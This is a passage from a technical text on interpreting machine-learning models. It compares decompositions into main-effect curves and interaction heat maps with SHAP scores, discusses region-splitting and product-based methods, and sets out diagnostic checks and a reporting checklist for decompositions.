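Components have the advantage of describing the whole model at once. For a model of the California data with eight inputs, eight curves and a few heat maps apply to all 20,640 districts. SHAP gives eight numbers for each district, or 165,120 in total, and someone has to plot them to find the pattern. Components also show which inputs interact and in what direction, and often only a few of the plots matter.

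An analyst can also edit a model through its components, which isn't possible with one score per feature. Hiabu and colleagues propose removing every interventional component that includes a protected characteristic such as sex. This leaves the model's prediction averaged over sex, with the other inputs unchanged. The average prediction for men and women can still differ afterwards, because their other inputs may differ.

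Defenders of scores can reply that a decomposition may not have few terms. Bordt and von Luxburg found classifiers that use many of the $2^d$ possible components. On census data about income, a random forest relied on interactions of very high order. So did $k$-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples and tended to be less accurate than an additive model. However, one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the neighbours, which counts against using the number of components to measure how hard a model is to explain.

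Even without higher-order interactions, a reader may face many heat maps, up to 28 for 8 inputs and 3,240 for 81. A heat map is also harder to read than a ranked list, because its values are corrections that mean little until the reader adds the curves for the two inputs. Five numbers in order of size may be more useful to a loan applicant who wants to know what counted most against them. The list always adds up to the prediction, whereas a selection of components leaves part of it unaccounted for.

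Bordt and von Luxburg combine the two displays by drawing one bar per input, divided into the main effect and the input's shares of the interactions in pairs, triples and larger groups. For $x_1$ in the first example of this section, the bar would show −11.7 from the main effect and +25 from the interaction, which add up to its score of +13.3. The reader gets a ranked list, and a bar with large parts of opposite sign is a warning to look at the heat map.

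### Splitting the inputs into regions

Another response is to look for regions of the input space where the choice between explanations hardly matters. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that methods disagree because they differ in how they count interactions and how they treat dependence.

One example is the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, where $x_1$ is Gaussian and $x_2$ is −1 or +1. The main effect of $x_1$ is zero. Its SHAP score is half of the interaction, $1.5x_1x_2$, and a method that compares predictions with and without $x_1$ when all other inputs are known gives it the whole interaction, $3x_1x_2$. If we look only at cases with $x_2 = 1$, the model is linear in $x_1$ and all three methods return $3x_1$. Looking within groups also removes disagreement caused by dependence between inputs. The input $x_4$ tends to be higher when $x_3$ is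 1 than when it is −1, so an observational average includes part of $x_3$'s effect in the effect of $x_4$, and an interventional average doesn't. Among cases with the same $x_3$, both averages give the same slope for $x_4$.

GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries splits on every input and chooses the one that most reduces the disagreement between two given explanations. For a gradient-boosted model of bike rentals, the explanations were each row's prediction curve and the average of those curves, the partial dependence plot. One level of splits left 30% of the original disagreement, two levels left 12% and three left 4%. Results for a neural network and a random forest were nearly the same. The disagreement between observational and interventional curves fell more slowly, to between 11% and 16% of its original level after three levels of splits.

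Three levels of splits can produce eight regions, which with ten inputs means up to 80 curves. A single heat map of hour and working day may be easier to read. Herbinger and colleagues reduce the number of regions by allowing pair interactions inside each region and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more inputs. For the bike data, GRANITE then splits on working day, giving one heat map of hour and temperature for working days and another for other days. They note that regions work best where effects change abruptly, and that smooth changes may require many regions. The method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of rows, so they learned the regions in their plots from 1,000 rows.

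### Studies of people reading explanations

There is little evidence on whether people understand curves better than scores. The most direct comparison is *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The study covered two tools, the additive models in InterpretML and the SHAP package. *NODE-GAM* (2021) summarizes the study as finding that people using the additive models answered questions significantly more accurately, were more confident in the explanations and reported less mental effort. Herren and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that many professional data scientists misinterpret Shapley values.

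This result favours curves, but the advantage could come from the simpler model. An additive model's curves are the model itself, whereas SHAP explains a separate black box that may contain interactions. Curves of a decomposed black box would leave out any interactions, and the study doesn't show whether people would read them as well as an additive model's curves.

*NODE-GAM* cites two other studies in support of curves, though neither result is a comparison with scores. Hegselmann and colleagues found additive models interpretable for doctors, and Tan and colleagues found that these models helped people discover more patterns than decision trees did.

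In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), participants rated how demanding they found the curves of additive models, and the number of kinks in a curve accounted for 86.4% of the variance in the ratings. This is a reason to smooth the jagged curves that purified tree models can produce, although the ratings measure perceived effort, not whether people read the curves correctly.

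In their original paper, Lundberg and Lee supported scores with a study in which online participants read short stories and divided the credit for an outcome. In one story, a sickness score was higher when only one of two symptoms was present. In another, three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. Participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with two other attribution methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. Equal sharing thus seems to match intuition, at least in small examples. But participants had to assign all the credit to individual symptoms or players, so they could not assign any to a combination.

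Other readers found SHAP plots difficult. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports what experts thought of explanations for automated decisions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Their verdicts on SHAP plots included "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me", and two participants thought the plots might mislead. Some still believed that the plots could help customers contest a decision by showing them where to inquire further.

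Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*. They conclude that novices use such tools out of curiosity, while experts look for efficiency and are more careful. A result from one group may therefore not hold for the other.

None of these studies tested purified components. To test them directly, researchers could explain the same black box to two randomly chosen groups, using purified curves and heat maps for one and SHAP scores for the other. They would then ask both groups what happens to a prediction when one input changes. The models $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ would be suitable test cases because they have the same SHAP scores at (1, 1).

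## Checking a decomposition and recognising when it misleads

Someone who reads every curve and heat map correctly can still draw wrong conclusions if the components fit the model badly or don't measure what the reader wants to know. Four calculations detect most bad fits, but none of them can show whether the model describes the world correctly.

### Reconstruction on fresh data

Before fitting the decomposition, the analyst sets some rows aside. On those rows, they add up the retained components, call the sum $\hat f$, and compare it with the model's output:

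$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E[(f-\hat f)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The fresh rows don't need known outcomes, because the target is the model's output. The square root of $1 - R^2$ gives the typical error for one prediction, as a fraction of the output's standard deviation. An $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves an error of 10%, and 0.9 leaves 32%. An error of 32% may be good enough for describing a model in general terms, but not for telling a loan applicant why the model rejected them.

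A low value can mean that the model relies on interactions of a higher order than the analyst kept, or that the fitted curves are not flexible enough to match the model. Ferrere and colleagues give both reasons for their values below 1. To tell these causes apart, the analyst can first make the curves more flexible at the same order, then add higher orders.

### Main effects left in the interactions

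The usual check, taken from the TreeHFD experiments, is the largest absolute correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects. A large value means the interaction still contains something a curve of one variable could show. Even exact components don't give exactly zero in a sample, because chance produces correlations of roughly one divided by the square root of the number of rows. When Ferrere and colleagues applied the check to the known components of a test function with 100,000 rows, the correlations averaged between 0.002 and 0.003, which is about what chance produces. With 768 rows, chance would produce correlations of about 0.04.

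A decomposition that stops at main effects passes the check automatically, so the zeros in the paper for such cases are uninformative. The check can also miss impure interactions. Take $f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$, where the inputs are standard Gaussian with correlation 0.5. Suppose a method returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ as main effects and $x_1x_2 - 0.5$ as the interaction. The interaction is uncorrelated with both main effects, yet 64% of its variance belongs in the main effects. The check misses this because the missing parts of the main effects are U-shaped curves, which are uncorrelated with the straight lines that the method returned.

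Averaging the interaction within narrow bins of each input is safer. In this example, the average is −0.5 near $x_1 = 0$ and +1.5 near $x_1 = 2$, whereas a pure interaction would average zero in both bins.

### Stability across samples

The analyst can repeat the decomposition of the same model on a second sample and compare the curves. If the two estimates have independent errors, half of their mean squared difference estimates the error variance of each. Dividing this by the variance of the estimated curve gives the approximate fraction of that variance due to noise.

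Retraining the model on new data instead tests whether another model from the same training procedure would have the same components. When Bénard split the Superconductivity data into halves, both the model and the sample changed, so that test measured the two kinds of instability together. If the curves agree for one fixed model but differ after retraining, using a larger sample to estimate the decomposition won't help.

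### Sensitivity to the reference distribution

The last check is to recompute the components under other plausible distributions of the inputs. For the product $x_1x_2$ of standard Gaussian inputs, the main effect at $x_1 = 2$ is 1.2 if the correlation is 0.5. It is 1.03 at a correlation of 0.4, 1.32 at 0.6, and zero if the inputs are independent. An error of 0.1 in the estimated correlation therefore changes this curve by 10% to 15%, but the curve could be zero in a different population. A large change means that the curve is specific to one population, not that the calculation is wrong. The COMPAS models are an example, since their effects changed under different weights.

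If the analyst has no rows from the other population, they can reweight the ones they have, but this reduces the effective sample size. In the earlier example of a hospital and its specialist clinic, 4% of patients in the training data have one condition and 8% have both, compared with 20% and 40% in the clinic. When weighted to match the clinic, 1,000 training rows have an effective sample size of about 310 (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

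### When single inputs explain almost nothing

*Poker Hand* is a dataset of 25,000 five-card hands, described by the rank and suit of each card. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, the main effects of a transformer (a type of neural network) trained on this dataset reached a reconstruction $R^2$ of only 0.003. The main effects are almost flat because a single card reveals little about the hand. Knowing that one card is a seven, for example, tells you almost nothing about whether the hand contains a pair, since the other four cards are as likely to match a seven as any other rank. The ranks still matter despite the flat curves, because together they determine whether there is a pair.

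This result alone doesn't show that the model needs interactions of very high order. The errors in the paper imply an output that averages about 0.5 and is nearly always close to 0 or 1, which fits a model that recognises hands without a pair (51% of all hands). For a perfect version of that model, the best second-order approximation, a sum of functions of two ranks, is a constant minus a multiple of the number of matching pairs of cards. It reproduces 73% of the variance and misses the rest mainly because three of a kind counts as three matches, although the output is the same as for a single pair. In this case, ten heat maps with the same diagonal pattern would explain most of what the curves miss.

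The paper also used 5,000 functions to rank the inputs by importance, and found the card ranks roughly ten times as important as the suits, as a poker player would expect. To make each hand's scores add up to the prediction, it divided the unexplained remainder equally among the ten inputs. Scores built this way add up even when the fit is poor, so checking their sum is no substitute for checking $R^2$.

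If $R^2$ stays low even with pairwise terms included, the curves and heat maps are still correct components, but they leave out most of the model's behaviour. The analyst should report this or look for regions of the input space where the model is simpler.

### Duplicated inputs and missing combinations

If two bits $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, the data can't determine which of them an effect belongs to, as with the duplicated temperature earlier. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* calls the attribution an arbitrary choice. Its closed-form algorithm makes that choice by column order, because it skips any function that earlier ones already reproduce.

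The paper tests this on the function

$$f = \mathrm{sign}(X_1 - X_2 + 0.5X_3),$$

where $X_3$ is a copy of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The main effect of $X_1$ accounts for 78% of the variance, and the main effect of $X_2$ and their interaction for 11% each. $X_3$ gets nothing. The paper presents this as the expected result, and it is a correct description of the function on these data.

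If the columns of $X_2$ and $X_3$ were exchanged, however, the algorithm would give the whole effect to $X_3$. That effect would be decreasing, because the function equals $\mathrm{sign}(X_1 - 0.5X_3)$ on the data, although raising $X_3$ alone in the formula can only increase the output. The order of the columns can thus determine both which input gets a curve and whether the curve has the same direction as the model's formula. The paper's remark that an input gets zero coefficients if the function doesn't depend on it also fails for duplicates. If a model uses only $X_3$, the algorithm still assigns the effect to $X_2$.

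The paper's other example has three possible points, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). Suppose the inputs are two drugs that doctors never prescribe together, and a model predicts a 10% risk of a side effect with neither drug, 20% with the first and 15% with the second. Adding 10 percentage points for the first drug and 5 for the second reproduces all three predictions. The closed form gives four functions, one more than three points need. The paper drops the interaction and calls the result the canonical decomposition because it is the simplest. Its reasoning is that an interaction isn't genuine if main effects can reproduce it on every possible input.

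Hierarchical orthogonality leads to the same answer without a separate preference for simplicity. It requires the interaction to average zero among patients who take the first drug. Only (1,0) occurs among them, so the interaction must be zero there. It is zero at (0,1) for the same reason, and since it must also average zero among patients who don't take the first drug, it is zero at (0,0). The decomposition is therefore unique even though (1,1) never occurs. When the inputs are two identical bits, the decomposition isn't unique, and a preference for simpler terms can't help because an effect of $X_1$ is exactly as simple as an effect of $X_2$.

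Even a unique decomposition does not show how the model behaves on the missing combination. The components predict a 25% risk for a patient who takes both drugs, while the model might return 90%. The reconstruction $R^2$ will still be 1 on any sample in which no patient takes both drugs.

The paper attributes the lack of uniqueness to the data rather than its method. This is right for duplicated inputs, since any decomposition into sums has the same problem. An analyst can check for non-uniqueness by predicting each input from the others, counting the empty cells in every pair table, and rerunning the decomposition with the columns reordered. If two inputs are copies, it is best to drop one and label the remaining input's curve with both names.

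### A main effect is not the result of changing one input

Take $f = x_1x_2$ once more, with standard Gaussian inputs and correlation 0.5. If $x_2 = 0$, the prediction is zero whatever $x_1$ is. The components still change when $x_1$ moves from 1 to 2:

| Inputs | Constant | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
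| (2, 0) | 0.5 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0 |

The main effect rises by 1.2 and the interaction falls by 1.2. Someone who looked only at the curve would expect the prediction to rise.

With independent inputs, the rise of the curve would equal the average change in prediction over the population, but with dependent inputs it doesn't. If everyone's $x_1$ moved from 1 to 2 while their $x_2$ stayed the same, the average change would be zero, because $X_2$ averages zero. Among people who actually have $x_1 = 1$, the average change would be 0.5. Predictions for people with $x_1 = 2$ average 1.5 higher than for people with $x_1 = 1$, partly because their $x_2$ is also higher on average. The curve's rise of 1.2 is the first input's part in the best approximation of the model by a sum of two curves, one for each input, and it differs from all three of these numbers.

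To find out how changing one input affects a prediction, the analyst should change it and run the model again. The components give nearly the same answer if $R^2$ is high and the new combination of inputs occurs in the data.

### Components are not causal effects

Changing an input in the model is also different from changing it in the world. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but nobody records which ones. Doctors give a high dose of a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The high dose lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

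A model whose only input is the dose will correctly predict a 25% risk for patients on the high dose and 16% for those on the low dose. Its single main effect is therefore +4.5 percentage points for the high dose and −4.5 for the low dose. This decomposition is exact and unique, and it would pass every check above. Yet giving everyone the high dose would lower the overall risk from 20.5% to 17.5%. The main effect has the wrong sign for a doctor choosing a dose, because the dose also indicates which patients are severely ill.

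Bénard lists "causal variable selection" among the properties of TreeHFD, but the theorem behind the phrase does not show that the method finds causes. It is the earlier result that, for a single tree, hierarchical orthogonality and interventional averages leave the same inputs without a component. The word "causal" comes from work by Janzing and colleagues. Bénard cites that work for the claim that interventional scores give causal effects under certain assumptions about how the variables cause one another, but the theorem contains no such assumptions.

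Observational averages credit an input that the tree ignores merely because it is correlated with one that the tree uses, and the result rules this out. But the theorem doesn't cover the size, sign or shape of the remaining components, which can differ between the two methods. For the correlated product, one method gives a U-shaped main effect and the other a flat line. The theorem also doesn't show that the inputs a tree uses cause the outcome, or that those it ignores don't. In the hospital example, the dose would get a component with the wrong sign, and the severity of the illness would get none because it isn't an input.

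### A faithful picture of an overfitted model

The model can be written as $f = m + e$, where $m$ is the true average outcome for given inputs and $e$ is the model's error. Each component splits the same way, into $f_S = m_S + e_S$. Every curve therefore contains part of the model's error, including whatever the model learned from noise in its training data. Using a larger or fresher sample for the decomposition doesn't remove $e_S$, because the error is part of the function being decomposed.

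The reconstruction $R^2$ can be high even when the model predicts poorly. For the neural network trained on the Pima diabetes data, Ferrere and colleagues report a reconstruction $R^2$ of 0.99, although the network classifies only 73% of patients correctly. The XGBoost model of the Nutrition data was an even clearer example, since TreeHFD reproduced it closely but the model predicted poorly.

To detect overfitting, the analyst needs real outcomes that the model hasn't seen. The usual sign is that the model is much less accurate on these outcomes than on its training data. It also helps to test how well the retained components alone predict the new outcomes. If they do as well as the full model, the omitted components didn't improve prediction, and the simpler description may be the better model. If both do badly, the curves may still help the analyst find out what went wrong, but the analyst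 shouldn't use them to learn about the data.

### When products describe a model better than sums

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, argue that adding up effects is the wrong way to describe models with strong interactions. Their main example is the outcome

$$x_1^2\,x_2\,(1+x_3)$$

plus a little noise, with independent Gaussian inputs. Because $1+x_3$ averages zero, the partial dependence curve of $x_1$ is flat, even though $x_1$ strongly affects the outcome. They trained several kinds of model on 100,000 observations, and all had a nearly flat curve for $x_1$.

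The Hoeffding decomposition of this function shows the importance of $x_1$, whose total index is two thirds, but it isn't easy to read. The main effect of $x_3$ accounts for 10% of the variance, the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_3$ for 21%, that of $x_2$ and $x_3$ for 23%, and the interaction of all three for 46%. A curve for the main effect and heat maps for the pairwise interactions would therefore reproduce only 54% of the variance, whereas the product of three curves describes the function completely.

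Liu and Hiabu's alternative, Tensor Separation Learning (TSL), builds a model in stages. Each stage subtracts one product from another, and each product contains one positive curve per input. The curves must be positive because a positive factor could otherwise lower the prediction when another factor is negative, so the sign of a single factor would be meaningless. For each input, the analyst can plot the geometric mean of its two curves, which shows their average size, and their ratio, which shows whether the input gives more weight to the added or the subtracted product. In the example, the plot of the geometric mean recovered the quadratic effect of $x_1$.

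Liu and Hiabu also compared prediction errors on 27 regression datasets. The table shows the errors for five of them, where lower is better. SepALS is an older method that also adds up products, and its two figures are for at most 2 and at most 10 products.

| Dataset | EBM | TSL, up to 10 stages | SepALS | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobility | 20.2 | 9.5 | 7.7, 22.9 | 17.7 |
| Auction verification | 1,738 | 624 | 997, 682 | 369 |
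| California housing | 48,866 | 49,376 | 195,728, 62,162 | 44,971 |
| Fish toxicity | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Red wine | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.56 |

Among the models that the paper counts as interpretable, SepALS was best on 13 datasets, and TSL and the EBM on five each. Models built from products were therefore best on 18 of the 27, which is good evidence that products are useful for prediction. But the figures come from a single split of each dataset, so the small differences mean little. The jump from 7.7 to 22.9 on the social mobility data when SepALS was allowed more products also suggests that these models can be fragile.

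The social mobility data are known to be additive on a logarithmic scale, so a defender of additive models could argue that an EBM trained on the logarithm of the output would have been a fairer comparison. Taking logarithms turns a single positive product into a sum, but it doesn't work for a function that changes sign or for a sum of several products.

Products also have their own difficulty with uniqueness. Liu and Hiabu acknowledge that different sets of curves can give the same predictions when some combinations of inputs don't occur, and that repeated fits of one stage sometimes ended in two different versions. The problem can arise even when every combination occurs. For any positive number $c$,

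$$x_1 + x_2 = \frac{(x_1+c)(x_2+c) - (x_1-c)(x_2-c)}{2c}.$$

If both inputs are always larger than $c$, this is a valid TSL stage with four positive curves. It describes a simple additive function, yet its curves change with the arbitrary choice of $c$.

The number of curves also matters. Ten stages with eight inputs can require 160 curves, and later stages may only correct earlier ones. On the California data, the first TSL stage predicted high prices in the inland desert, where the longitude of Los Angeles meets the latitude of the San Francisco Bay Area, and the second stage had to subtract them.

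An analyst can keep the decomposition and look for products inside it. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the interaction of two inputs is a product of two curves, $a(x_1)\,b(x_2)$. The method divides the range of $x_1$ into intervals and measures how steeply the prediction changes with $x_1$ for each row, as ALE does. Within each interval, it fits these slopes with a sum of curves in the other inputs. If the interaction is a product, its slope in $x_1$ is $a'(x_1)\,b(x_2)$, so the curve for $x_2$ differs between intervals only in scale. SAILS rescales the curves to agree at one reference point and calculates the $R^2$ of a single curve fitted to them all. If the $R^2$ is at least 0.9, the analyst can replace the interaction's heat map with a curve.

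In simulations with nine inputs and 1,000 observations, this measure separated products from other interactions perfectly, as long as the inputs were independent and interacted only in pairs. Three-way interactions made it much less reliable, even for inputs that weren't part of them. Correlation between inputs also made it miss true products, partly because a product in the model need not be a product in the decomposition. At correlation 0.5, for example, the pure interaction of $x_1x_2$ is $x_1x_2 - 0.4(x_1^2+x_2^2) + 0.3$, which can't be written as a function of $x_1$ times a function of $x_2$. At a correlation of about 0.85, SAILS couldn't compute the measure.

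Heiß and colleagues then applied SAILS to an XGBoost model that explained 92% of the test-data variance in hourly power consumption in Tetouan, Morocco. Solar radiation interacted with all six other inputs, but none of the interactions passed the threshold. The one with wind speed came closest, at 0.889. This is weak evidence that products are rare in such models, because radiation depends strongly on the hour and the season, and SAILS tends to miss products under such dependence. For a particular model, it is more informative to fit both forms and compare their errors on fresh data and the number of plots each needs.

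### What to report

A reader can judge a decomposition only if its report states:

- which model the analyst decomposed, and how accurately it predicts outcomes it hasn't seen;
- the output and its scale, such as log-odds or probability;
- the reference distribution, with the source, number and weights of the rows;
- the separating rule, the software and the highest order of interaction;
- the reconstruction $R^2$ on fresh rows, for main effects alone and with interactions;
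- how much of a main effect remains in the interactions;
- any duplicated inputs or empty cells, and how the method dealt with them;
- how far the curves move with a new sample, a retrained model or another plausible population;
- whether the conclusions concern the model, the data or the effect of an intervention, and what other evidence supports any causal claim.
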